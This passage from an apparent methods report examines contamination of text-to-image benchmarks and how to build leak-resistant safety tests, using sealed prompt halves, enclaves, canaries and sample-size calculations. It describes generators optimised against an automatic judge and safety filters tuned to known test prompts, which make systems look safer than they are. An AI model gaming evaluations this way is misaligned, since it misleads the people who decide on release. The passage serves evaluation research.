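GenEval scores can also rise with little change in DPG-Bench scores when there is no known leak. In *Draw and Tell*, Khan, Chen and Song (2026) taught generators to write descriptions of the pictures they draw, and ran ordinary fine-tuning for comparison. They used 114,700 generated pictures with prompts based on those of real users, and report checking that the data contained no benchmark prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 68.4 to 73.4 on GenEval, but only from 84.20 to 84.58 on DPG-Bench.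 The GenEval counting score rose by almost nine points. On another generator, FLUX.2 [klein], the same data added 0.9 points on GenEval and 2.0 on DPG-Bench, while the GenEval position score fell by nine points. Changes of this size can therefore come from the general makeup of the training data.

A third possibility is that the template pairs teach the model to handle very short prompts. Many generators expand a user's prompt into a longer description before drawing. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested six models with GenEval prompts expanded in this way, and the automatic scores rose by 6 to 17 points without further training. The models could therefore already draw many of the scenes they had failed to draw from the short prompts. Training on a few thousand examples in the short format might have the same effect. That would help people who type short prompts, but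 the higher scores would be little evidence of better counting or colour.

The strongest sign of a narrow effect comes from comparing a student model, BLIP3-o, with its teacher, GPT-4o. In the results that Xie and colleagues collected, BLIP3-o, whose developers created BLIP3o-60k, scores 83% on GenEval, against GPT-4o's 84%. It beats GPT-4o on position, 86% to 74%, but trails it by 5.5 points on DPG-Bench. Filtering out a teacher's mistakes can let a student beat it, but general improvement should also have narrowed the gap on DPG-Bench.

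The evidence suggests that the leak probably raised the score by a few points, but it doesn't show how much of that gain came from useful practice. To find out, a developer could replace the 7,000 pairs with 7,000 differently worded ones that teach the same skills using objects outside COCO. If the score stayed near 85, the missing practice would explain the drop. If it were near 81, familiarity with the test's words and format would be the better explanation.

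### Comparing texts

Text is much easier to search than images, and several papers from 2026 describe their checks in detail. Chen and Pan trained on COCO captions and tested on GenEval and DPG-Bench. They took one caption for each of 118,287 photographs, removed punctuation, converted the text to lowercase, and discarded duplicates, which left 117,574 captions. None exactly matched a prompt in either benchmark.

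They then looked for near-verbatim overlap. For a caption *a* and a prompt *b*, they calculated

*C*(*a*, *b*) = *LCS*(*a*, *b*) / min(|*a*|, |*b*|)

where |*a*| and |*b*| are the numbers of words and *LCS* is the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, not necessarily side by side. They removed a caption if this share was at least 0.80 and both texts had at least five words. Dividing by the shorter length means that a prompt contained in a longer caption scores 1. The rule removed 186 captions for resembling GenEval prompts and five for resembling DPG-Bench prompts, or 0.16% of the total.

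These 186 captions cannot be copies of GenEval prompts, because people wrote COCO's captions years before the test existed. The formula also gives high scores to ordinary phrases. For example, "a black and white photo of a train" scores 1 against "a photo of a train". Removing such captions does little harm when more than 117,000 remain, but the number removed is not a count of leaks.

*SLAI T-Rex-V2*, a November 2026 report on language models for planning and scheduling problems, describes a check for templates shared between training and test data. The check compares 5,008 training records with 393 versions of the test problems, looking for exact matches, texts that become identical when all numbers are masked, and nearest neighbours with a wording similarity of at least 0.72. None of these three searches found a match. A similar check for GenEval would have to mask objects, colours and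 positions as well as numbers.

The next table applies three of these methods to one prompt in GenEval's format, "a photo of a red car and a blue bench". The training texts are invented.

| Training text | Exact match | Word overlap *C* | Same template after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a red car and a blue bench. | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
| a faded photo of a red car and a blue bench in the rain | No | 1.00 | No |
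| a photo of a green bus and a white cat | No | 0.60 | Yes |
| a blue bench with a red car beside it | No | 0.44 | No |

The word-overlap rule would also catch the green bus text, because developers compare each text with all 553 GenEval prompts and this one contains every word of "a photo of a bus" in order. GenEval's shortest prompts therefore make the rule good at finding the templates, but DPG-Bench has no prompts that short.

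### What the text checks miss

The last row of the table describes the same scene as the test prompt, yet none of the three methods flags it. A search based on meaning might find it, but would also match many ordinary captions about cars and benches. Such paraphrases are already online. The public code of BAGEL, another image generator, includes the expanded GenEval prompts that Kamath and colleagues used. A training set could include those expansions without the original wording.

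In DPG-Bench, the prompts that GPT-4 expanded from COCO captions may not keep the captions' words in order. Chen and Pan's five matches may therefore miss other captions that were expanded into test prompts.

A training set can also contain the same kinds of problems as a test without sharing any wording. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* found no matching texts, but 36 of the 45 hard combinations of scenario and mathematical technique in its test also appear in the training data. About 53% of the training records contain at least one of these shared combinations. The report attributes this overlap to common families of problems, so it counts as resemblance rather than contamination.

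Exposure to a benchmark is harder to detect when a model is trained with reinforcement learning. The model generates pictures, a scoring program rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to produce more pictures like the highly rated ones. GenEval's templates and scoring code are public, so a developer could generate thousands of new prompts, remove every exact test prompt and use GenEval's scorer for the ratings. An exact-match check would find nothing, but the model would have trained on prompts in the test's format and learned to produce pictures that the scorer rates highly.

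Chen and Pan's experiments show why training against a benchmark's scorer matters, although they didn't use GenEval's. They trained a generator to score well with a fixed judge, built from the part of the same model that interprets images. The judge's ratings rose, but the GenEval score fell by 7.6 points. The correlation between the judge's rankings and those of three outside scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, most raters thought the original model followed the prompt better in 70 cases, and the trained model in 24. If GenEval's scorer had been the judge, the GenEval score would have risen.

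The choice of rating model affects the benchmark score even when no prompts overlap. Chen and Pan trained the same generator with two other kinds of rating. Ratings from models of human preference raised its GenEval score from 49.5% to 51.5%. Ratings from a vision-language model that checked whether each picture matched its prompt, which is also what GenEval tests, raised it from 49.5% to 56.0%. Training with such ratings is a legitimate way to improve a generator, and a text search could not detect it.

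### Errors in the judge

Contamination makes a GenEval score too high, but the automatic judge can make it too low. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human ratings of pictures from eight models, three for each picture. They tested the models with and without expanded prompts where the model supported them. Without expanded prompts, the automatic score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 17.7 points below the human score. With them, people judged 96.7% of its pictures correct, so the benchmark has little room left to measure progress.

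Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap benchmark drift. They argue that the detector and CLIP were trained on older pictures and make mistakes on the output of newer generators. COCO's photographs usually show a dining table from above, surrounded by chairs or people. The detector recognised such a table from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled a table from BAGEL as a bench and marked the picture as incorrect.

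Misreading newer pictures isn't the only possible cause, because a judge that never gets worse would also fall further behind as generators improve. Let *H* be the share of pictures that people consider correct, and suppose the judge makes a mistake on 15% of correct pictures and 15% of incorrect ones. The automatic score is then

0.85·*H* + 0.15·(1 − *H*) = 0.15 + 0.70·*H*

When fewer than half of the pictures are correct, more are wrongly accepted than wrongly rejected, so the score is slightly too high. When nearly all are correct, almost every mistake lowers the score. The 15% error rate was chosen to fit the data, but it is close to the 17% disagreement that Ghosh and colleagues measured in 2023.

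| Model, without expanded prompts | Human score | GenEval's automatic score | Score with a constant 15% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
| BAGEL | 87.7 | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
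| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 80.2 |

A constant error rate predicts the automatic score to within 2.5 points for six of the eight models. The judge scores FLUX.1-dev, and especially Gemini, lower than predicted, which supports the argument that it misreads some newer pictures. For the other six, most of the gap between human and automatic scores could come from an imperfect judge scoring better generators. Comparing human and automatic verdicts picture by picture, instead of in total, would show how much each cause contributes.

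Either way, the errors can change a ranking. People put Gemini slightly ahead of Qwen-Image, while the automatic judge put it six points behind.

### When the two errors offset each other

Suppose a generator draws 75% of new prompts correctly, and training on GenEval's templates raises this to 86% on the test. If the judge mislabels 15% of both correct and incorrect images, the measured score would be 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.86, or about 75%. This matches the generator's accuracy on new prompts only because the judge's errors offset the gain from training on the templates.

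A comparison with another model would still be wrong. A generator that had never trained on the templates and drew 80% of the prompts correctly would score only 71%, so the weaker, contaminated model would appear four points better. Correcting only the judge's errors would widen that gap to six points, because the contaminated model would then score 86% and the other model 80%.

The errors may also interact. Training on simple, clearly arranged pictures of COCO objects could make a generator's output easier for the detector to analyze, even if people saw no improvement. This could explain some of the four points that Harmon lost without the template pairs. Human ratings of both fine-tuned versions would show whether it does.

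Very high scores suggest that some systems benefit from producing pictures that suit the automatic scorer. RAISE reaches 94% on GenEval, while Gemini with expanded prompts scored only 82.1%, even though people judged 96.7% of its pictures correct. A perfect system could beat Gemini by only 3.3 points in human ratings, so better pictures alone are unlikely to explain RAISE's 12-point lead. RAISE uses visual tools to check its pictures, which may favour pictures whose objects a detector can identify easily, even without any test prompts in the training data.

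### GenEval 2

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published GenEval 2, a harder replacement for GenEval. It has 800 prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The prompts draw on 40 objects, half of them from outside COCO, along with 18 colours, materials and patterns, nine relations, and counts from two to seven. Each prompt has three to ten requirements. In human ratings of part of the test, the best of the eight models satisfied every requirement in only 35.8% of cases.

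Its automatic judge, Soft-TIFA, sends a vision-language model one question per requirement and records the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The main score is the geometric mean of these probabilities (the *n*th root of their product for *n* requirements). A picture that clearly meets nine of ten requirements, with a probability of 0.99 each, and clearly fails the last, with 0.01, scores about 0.63. A person who requires everything to be right would give it zero, so Soft-TIFA scores and strict human scores are not directly comparable.

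Scores on GenEval 2 have since risen sharply for systems that check and revise their own images. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) tested several such methods with the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B, letting each use the image model up to 32 times per prompt.

| Method | Soft-TIFA score | Image-model uses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, no checking | 34.16% | 1.0 |
| Best of 32 pictures | 41.60% | 32.0 |
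| RAISE | 52.23% | 19.8 |
| EPIC | 71.46% | 13.6 |

EPIC turns each prompt into a fixed list of requirements, checks every picture against the list, and then edits the picture or starts again. This raised the GenEval 2 score by 37 points without further training the generator, so scores from single pictures and from repeated attempts should be ranked separately. Some of the gain could also come from similarities between EPIC's checks and the benchmark's judge. EPIC uses a Qwen3-VL model to interpret prompts and for some of its checks, and Kamath and colleagues tested Soft-TIFA with a smaller model from the same family.

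GenEval 2 also relies on public templates. Its larger vocabulary allows up to about 160 million prompts with two objects and every optional detail, too many for a training set to cover. But a developer could train on a few thousand prompts in the same format, as happened with GenEval in BLIP3o-60k. Testing on newly generated prompts would avoid exact copies but would not remove the advantage of having trained on the format.

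## Building safety tests that the model has not seen

Developers use safety tests to help decide whether an image system is ready for release, so a misleading result can do more harm than an inflated GenEval score. The usual test consists of prompts that ask for harmful pictures or could easily lead to them. Its main result is the unsafe rate, the percentage of prompts for which the system shows an unsafe picture.

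### How a leak changes the unsafe rate

Commercial systems usually combine a generator with several filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that refuses some requests before they reach the generator, and a monitor that checks the prompt, any uploaded pictures and the finished image. Developers who know the test prompts can train the generator to respond to them with harmless pictures, or train the filters to block them. This lowers the unsafe rate on those prompts, but the system may still produce the same unsafe images when people word their requests differently.

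If a system shows an unsafe picture for 10% of new prompts but only 5% of known ones, a test on the known prompts makes it look twice as safe as it is. This can happen by accident if a safety team collects public examples of harmful requests to train a filter and picks up a public test along with them.

Leaks can also make a system look less safe. Some web pages show a risky prompt next to the picture that an older generator made from it. A generator trained on such pairs gets practice at drawing what the test prompts describe, so its unsafe rate may rise. Whether a leak makes the system look more or less safe depends on what the training data pairs with the prompt.

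A test of a system that reads images might give it a photograph and ask whether the photograph shows something dangerous. If the photograph and its label were in the training data, the model may repeat the memorised label but misjudge a new photograph of the same kind of scene.

A low unsafe rate can also hide excessive blocking. A filter tuned to known prompts may refuse harmless requests that use the same words, so a good test includes harmless prompts too.

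### Public prompt sets

I2P, short for Inappropriate Image Prompts, is one of the best-known public sets. Researchers released it in 2023 along with Safe Latent Diffusion, a method for making Stable Diffusion's output safer. The set contains about 4,700 prompts from Lexica, a website that displayed users' prompts next to the pictures Stable Diffusion had made from them. Like COCO's photographs, these prompts were online before they became a test, and the matching pictures were online too.

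*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer set of 6,432 prompts, each with risk categories and a written reason for the risk, and uses it to compare eight generators, nine defence methods and five safety filters. The paper argues that earlier sets cover too few kinds of risk, label them too coarsely and contain many ineffective prompts. A low unsafe rate on an old set can therefore come from weak prompts as well as from leaks into the training data.

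*T2ISafety* (2025) describes a much larger collection of 70,000 prompts and 68,000 generated pictures, which people labelled. Its 44 categories cover fairness and privacy as well as harmful content. The team also built a judge model, ImageGuard, to replace human checks. Other developers could reasonably train a filter on labelled pictures like these, but those pictures would then be a poor test of the filter.

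### The evidence for leakage

The case for hidden safety prompts is inferred from capability tests. Removing prompts in GenEval's format from the BLIP3o-60k training set lowered one generator's GenEval score by about four points. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* cites a check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of the ten recent ones. Twenty problems are too few for a precise estimate, and the recent ones may have been harder, but such a large gap suggests memorisation.

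The same mechanism could affect safety training, because developers teach a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests by training it on examples, much as they teach it to count objects. The size of the effect may differ, however, because GenEval has six narrow templates, while harmful requests vary widely in wording and subject. Training on one safety test may therefore help less with other harmful requests, and the gap between known and new prompts could be larger. But developers already train on many safety examples of their own, so a few thousand more from a public test may add little.

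To measure a leak, researchers need known and unknown prompts of equal difficulty, because a system's poor performance on harder prompts is not evidence of a leak. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, as relatively well aligned in regulated visual risk categories but brittle when prompts are adversarial or ambiguous. Prompts written to defeat safeguards should produce more failures even if the developers have never seen the standard test.

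### What Google and OpenAI disclose

Google has long separated some of its safety testers from its model developers. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) distinguishes development evaluations, on which Imagen 4 did as well as or better than Imagen 3, from assurance evaluations. Specialised teams designed and ran the assurance evaluations independently of the development team. These evaluations covered content safety, including child safety, and the representation of people.

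*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a July 2025 report on a family of models that read images, contains the clearest statement about hidden prompts. Google's assurance testers gave the development team only high-level findings and withheld the individual prompt sets to prevent overfitting. Developers can therefore learn that a model has a problem with violent content, for example, without learning which prompts revealed it.

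Google's later cards for image generators are less specific. *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) describe assurance tests by evaluators outside the development team, but none mentions withheld prompts. Google may still withhold them, since it used the same general approach for Gemini 2.5. The cards give detailed human preference scores for picture quality and editing but no rates of unsafe output, so readers cannot compare the models' safety.

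Google also uses tests that change as they run. For Gemini Omni Flash, a model that mainly makes video, it supplemented human testers and fixed tests with automated red teaming, in which software searches for weaknesses (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, 2026).

OpenAI publishes more numbers. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, it tested the whole system, including the filters, with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The table gives the results for the model it calls Sunburst.

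| Prompts | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |

The low unsafe rate for sexual content depends almost entirely on blocking. If OpenAI had tuned its filters to these prompts, new prompts would be most likely to raise the unsafe rate in this category. For extremism, the system usually drew a safe picture, so the unsafe rate there depends more on the generator's own behaviour.

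The 0% unsafe rate for extremism is weaker evidence than it looks. The published percentages are consistent with a category of only 39 prompts, and zero failures in 39 independent trials are compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 7%.

OpenAI says its findings apply to a "fixed adversarial test set", but doesn't explain who can see the prompts. It ran the same prompts on ChatGPT Images 2.0, which had an overall unsafe rate of 1.64%. The newer system's rate was 1.09%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reusing a test makes two versions easier to compare, but if engineers had fixed the older system's failures one by one, the new rate would partly reflect those fixes. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card, from April 2026, also describes prompts that OpenAI designed to provoke violations.

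Both companies have released newer image models since publishing these cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists ChatGPT Images 2.6, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Nano Banana 2.1, whose card was updated in October 2026.

### Splitting one pool of prompts

MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, runs a family of safety benchmarks called AILuminate. According to the consortium's *Robust Assessment Standard*, its suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed. MLCommons then split the prompts into a public practice test and a hidden official test. It lists 12,000 prompts per language for each test, covering 12 kinds of hazard.

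Developers can use the public prompts to find problems and the hidden ones to check whether their fixes work more generally. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users* page, developers can run the practice prompts with an open-source judge on their own computers or with a private judge online. The official test uses the hidden prompts and the private judge, and only its results may appear under the MLCommons name.

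Hiding the judge makes it harder to train a model just to score well with that particular judge, which Chen and Pan's experiments showed is a risk for image generators. It also prevents outsiders from studying the judge's mistakes. AILuminate's listed tests score text answers, including some to prompts that contain a picture, so their design could be adapted for image generators, but the tests can't be used on them as they are.

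If the two parts are equally hard, the difference between a system's scores on them measures how much the practice score overstates its safety. A gap does not show misconduct, because MLCommons publishes the practice prompts for developers to use.

### Leaks through query logs

A secret prompt is no longer secret once a tester sends it to a hosted model, because every request contains the complete test item, which the company can store. Truong and colleagues contrast this with school examinations, where students see the questions briefly and forget most of them.

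Developers are especially likely to notice safety prompts, because their monitoring systems are built to detect such requests. OpenAI says it monitors its image system both in real time and afterwards, and has used feedback to retrain its safety classifiers. It also lists information from users among the training data for its 2.5 image models. OpenAI doesn't necessarily train on every logged prompt, and customers' contracts may forbid it. But a tester without such a contract should assume that the company has seen the prompts.

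If a tester uploads a new photograph to check how a system reads or edits it, the company may keep the photograph with the request. A human reviewer might then add the correct answer, which would fully contaminate the test even though it had never been on the web.

Contracts that forbid companies from storing the prompts or training on them reduce the risk, though outsiders usually cannot check compliance. Testers can also treat each prompt as public after its first use. A pool of 12,000 hidden prompts would last 27 rounds of 430 without reuse. Running every system on the same 430 prompts in a round keeps the results comparable, but all the companies involved may then have those prompts.

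### What secrecy costs

Sealed prompts, which testers never show to developers, prevent direct training on the test, but developers can still learn from repeated scores. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system on the same 430 sealed prompts, and every version has a true unsafe rate of 10%. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the lowest of the 20 will on average be about 7.3% by chance. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the result is misleading even though no prompt leaked. Testers can limit the number of attempts and use new prompts for the final result.

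The main drawback of sealing a test is that outsiders cannot repeat it, find badly written prompts or dispute a picture's label. Truong and colleagues also warn about conflicts of interest when a company builds a private test and sells services to the developers it ranks. They recommend keeping the test content private while publishing what the test measures, how it works and the evidence that it is valid. Their examples include the face recognition tests of the US standards agency NIST, which often keeps the images secret even after a test ends.

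Two further steps would recover some reproducibility. Before a test, the organisers can publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed file, a short code that reveals nothing useful about a large file but changes if anyone edits it. When they retire the prompts, they can publish the file and the systems' outputs. Anyone can then confirm that the organisers used those prompts and recheck the scoring. However, the published prompts become training material, so the organisers need a steady supply of new ones.

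### Photographs, marker strings and overlap reports

Testing with newly taken photographs avoids contamination from copies already on the web, which were the main source of COCO's contamination. This works only if the photographers keep the photographs off public sites, and photographs of people require consent. The new photographs may still resemble training images, but that doesn't count as contamination.

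New photographs also cannot cover every hazard, because some would be illegal or dangerous to take. Tests for those hazards need either specialists with legal authority or prompts that people can judge without producing the forbidden material.

A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random code that benchmark authors put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. If a language model can complete the code from its first few characters, the model almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. The method takes little effort and catches whole benchmark files that a crawler collected by accident.

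Marker strings suit image-text data less well. A crawler that builds a training corpus keeps a picture and its alt text but discards the rest of the page, including the marker. Anyone who copies one prompt into a forum post will probably omit the marker too. Test creators could put the marker in every caption, but a vision-language model that rewrites the captions would remove it. Marker strings also don't stop a developer who chooses to train on the test.

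A published overlap report lets readers discount affected test items, and it is one of the few safeguards that work after training. But it depends on the detector and on access to the training data. If the test is sealed, a third party would have to run the search for overlap, because the testers don't want to hand over their prompts, nor the developer its corpus. For safety tests, the search should cover the data used to train filters, judge models and refusals as well as the generator's image-text pairs.

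### Fresh prompts for each round

Software can write new prompts for every test, so there is no fixed list to leak. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for testing how well generators follow prompts and how good their pictures look. It does not test safety, but its method could be adapted to do so.

The test prompts are built from 14,845 long image descriptions in DOCCI, a public collection. Each description was split into six parts: the subject, logical constraints such as counts or positions, the setting, the lighting, the camera view and the medium. To make a prompt, the software selects compatible parts, and a language model turns them into a sentence. For tests of prompt following, it also produces a checklist for the judge. The parts can be combined in about a trillion ways, so memorising individual prompts would be of little use.

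To compare two generators, the system gives both the same 15 prompts and records which one wins more often. It then updates each generator's estimated rating and the uncertainty around it. A new generator's rating usually settles after about 30 rounds, or 450 pictures. In a check on 450 comparisons, the automatic judges' verdicts exactly matched people's in 81% of cases.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when someone tunes a generator to a known set. They drew four sets of 500 prompts from the same source. Without retraining Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they tried 26 combinations of generation settings on the first set, then tested the best one on the other three. According to one automatic judge, the chosen settings kept at most 14% of their advantage over the default settings on the new sets, and did slightly worse than the default on one of them.

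If the 26 combinations were equally good and the first set's winner had simply been lucky, it should have ranked around 13th or 14th on the new sets. Instead, it ranked 23rd, 21st and 22nd. Random differences between sets of prompts would rarely produce such a consistent reversal, so the first set may have differed from the others in some further way. The experiment still shows that settings can fit one set of 500 prompts and work poorly on the next. Engineers who choose a filter's threshold on a fixed safety test could have the same problem.

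The results differed for the other generator, FLUX.2-klein-4B. Its tuned settings ranked between third and sixth of 24 on the new sets, but were only marginally better than the default settings.

To adapt this approach to safety, testers would need to measure how often each generator produces unsafe outputs. DynT2I-Eval rates generators relative to one another, but a safety decision depends on the absolute rate. Testers would also need to account for differences in difficulty between fresh prompt sets, because a system may appear to improve when one month's prompts are milder. They could run the same reference system on every set to see how much of the change came from the prompts. As with GenEval, developers could still train on the public format.

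### Outside custody

Someone outside the developer can keep the prompts and run the test. This prevents the developer from seeing them or choosing which results to publish, but it has traditionally required one side to trust the other. Either the testers send their prompts to the developer, or the developer gives the testers a copy of a valuable model.

In August, Google DeepMind (2026) described a way to avoid this choice. The model and the prompts are both loaded into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot normally read. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports on the pilot, in which AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own prompts. OpenMined's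 software, PySyft, handled the submission, approval and running of the tests.

Both sides need proof that the enclave is running the agreed program, and *Attestable Audits* (2025) explains how the hardware provides it. A secure chip measures the firmware and software as they load, and signs the measurements with a key that nobody can extract. Each side compares the signed measurements with the expected values before sending any secrets. This lets them refuse a version with a known flaw, but doesn't protect them against unknown flaws. Known weaknesses include side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing or memory use, and direct attacks on the protected memory.

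The technique is moving from trials towards regular use. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier small test with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The test used an open model in place of Anthropic's own. NIST has also announced a collaboration with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the model and the data.

Image systems would be harder to test this way. The Google pilot tested a language model, whereas an image product may include a generator, a prompt checker and one or more image monitors. If any of these ran outside the enclave, someone with access to its logs could read the prompts. Testing the generator alone would be easier, but would leave out the filters that OpenAI's unsafe rate for sexual content depends on.

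### A protocol with matched halves

The following protocol combines several of these safeguards. It is designed for a system that both generates images and answers questions about them, and it uses the same items to measure safety and leakage.

1. **Publish the rules.** The organisers describe the hazards, what counts as unsafe and how they will score borderline cases. They keep the items secret at this stage.
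2. **Write the items in pairs.** The two items in a pair cover the same hazard, task and language and are about equally difficult, but have different wording and show different scenes. Half of the pairs test picture making, and half use newly taken photographs to test picture reading. Harmless pairs with similar vocabulary test for excessive blocking.
3. **Remove near copies.** If both halves contained almost the same item, training on the public one would also improve the sealed result and hide the leak.
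4. **Toss a coin for each pair.** One item goes into the public half and the other into the sealed half. Random assignment prevents the organisers from putting the easier items in one half, even unintentionally.
5. **Measure the starting gap.** Before publishing anything, the organisers run both halves on several open models on their own computers. The unsafe rates should be similar.
6. **Publish one half.** An outside custodian keeps the other, and the organisers publish its hash.
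7. **Test new systems on both halves.** The custodian uses the same settings for both, ideally inside an enclave, and mixes the items so that human raters and judge models don't know which half each one came from.
8. **Report both rates and retire used items.** The sealed rate is the safety result. The gap between the halves shows how much the public half overstates safety.

The starting measurement helps correct for imperfect matching. Suppose the open models have unsafe rates of 9% on the public half and 10% on the sealed half before publication. A year later, a new system has rates of 5% and 10%. The gap has grown from one point to five, so the estimated effect of publication is four points. The correction is approximate, because an item that is easy for the older models may be hard for the new one.

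A gap in the opposite direction could mean that the generator trained on the public prompts alongside unsafe pictures. If there is no gap, developers may have avoided training on the public half, or their training on it may have generalised well to the sealed items. Either way, the public half is a fair guide to the system's safety.

The sealed photographs would also serve as the matching offline comparison set that COCO lacks. Membership inference on the sealed and public halves could then show whether a developer had trained on all the public photographs.

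### How many items a test needs

The size of the test depends on the smallest gap it has to detect. For two unsafe rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of prompts needed in each half is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true rates are equal. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the given size. For rates of 5% and 10%, the calculation is

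7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

Testing a system that both makes and reads pictures takes this many items for each task, or about 1,720 for the two, plus the harmless ones. Several common complications increase the number needed.

| What the test has to detect | Items per half |
|---|---|
| 5% against 10% | 430 |
| The same gap, with a judge that is wrong 10% of the time | 1,300 |
| 1% against 2% | 2,300 |
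| 5% against 10% in each of 12 hazard categories | 9,100 |
| 9% against 10% | 13,500 |

Judge errors shrink the gap between the measured rates. If a judge mislabels 10% of both safe and unsafe pictures, true rates of 5% and 10% appear as 14% and 18%. The figure for 12 categories accounts for a stricter significance level, because testing each category at 5% would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. That figure is still less than the 12,000 prompts in each part of AILuminate.

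The last row covers a leak of only part of the public half. If training on a fifth of the public prompts cuts the unsafe rate on those prompts from 10% to 5%, the rate for the whole public half falls only to 9%. A test with 430 items per half would usually miss a drop that small. The row for 1% against 2% applies to systems whose filters already block most unsafe pictures, such as OpenAI's.

Making several pictures per prompt helps less than writing more prompts, because pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, four pictures from one prompt carry as much information as 1.6 independent prompts. With four pictures per prompt, the test would need about 270 prompts per half instead of 430, but more than twice as many pictures.

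### An experiment on known amounts of leakage

The matched halves can detect a gap, but it would take an experiment to show how much leakage produces a gap of a given size. The design of *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) could be used for this, although the study does not measure test leaks. In that paper, "contamination" means unsafe pictures in the training data, whether or not any test items are among them.

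They trained the same generator, with 1.2 billion parameters, on seven datasets that differed in size and in the share of unsafe pictures. They then gave each version 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 risky ones. An automatic classifier, LlavaGuard, labelled both the training pictures and the generated ones. The table gives the share of generated pictures labelled unsafe for each kind of prompt. The fourth column is calculated from the training length, which was the same for every version.

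| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Different unsafe pictures | Times the model trained on each | Unsafe rate, risky prompts | Unsafe rate, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | – | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 3 | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 96,000 | 13 | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26 | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 26 | 23.8% | 0.6% |
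| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26 | 29.0% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 256 | 26.0% | 1.4% |

More unsafe training pictures led to more unsafe results, but only for risky prompts. The effect levelled off, with little difference between training sets with 5% and 9.6% unsafe pictures. The version trained without unsafe pictures still had an unsafe rate of 18.3% on risky prompts, partly because another team had trained its text encoder on web data. With an encoder designed for safety, the unsafe rate across all 10,000 prompts fell from 16.6% to 9.6%.

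Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the share of unsafe pictures matters and their absolute number does not. Their best evidence is that the same 96,000 unsafe pictures had a larger effect in a dataset of one million than in one of eight million. But every version trained for 100,000 steps of 256 pictures, so the model trained on each unsafe picture about 26 times with the smaller dataset and about three times with the larger one. When training length is fixed, the share of unsafe pictures also determines how often the model trains on unsafe pictures, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

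That distinction would matter for test leaks, where the danger is that a model learns particular items. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one open generator on the public half of a matched test, pairing each prompt with a harmless picture. They would vary the share of the public half that leaks (for example, 0%, 20% and 100%) and, separately, how many times the model trains on each leaked item (once, 10 times or 100 times). The main result would be the gap between scores on the public and sealed halves for each combination.

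The experiment needs two control groups. One set of copies should train on the same number of safety prompts from outside the test. Ordinary safety training should lower the unsafe rate on both halves, while memorising the test should lower it mainly on the public half. Another set should train only on ordinary pictures, because fine-tuning alone can change the unsafe rate. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their seven versions on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of which the classifier had flagged as unsafe, the unsafe rates rose by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points.

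Their study also shows why the judge should be independent of the training. LlavaGuard selected the unsafe training pictures and scored the main results, so its mistakes could have affected both. Three other classifiers largely confirmed the pattern but disagreed about the overall level. For the version trained without unsafe pictures, the unsafe rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on the classifier. That spread is twice the five-point gap that the 430-item test can detect, so researchers should compare the two halves only with the same judge.
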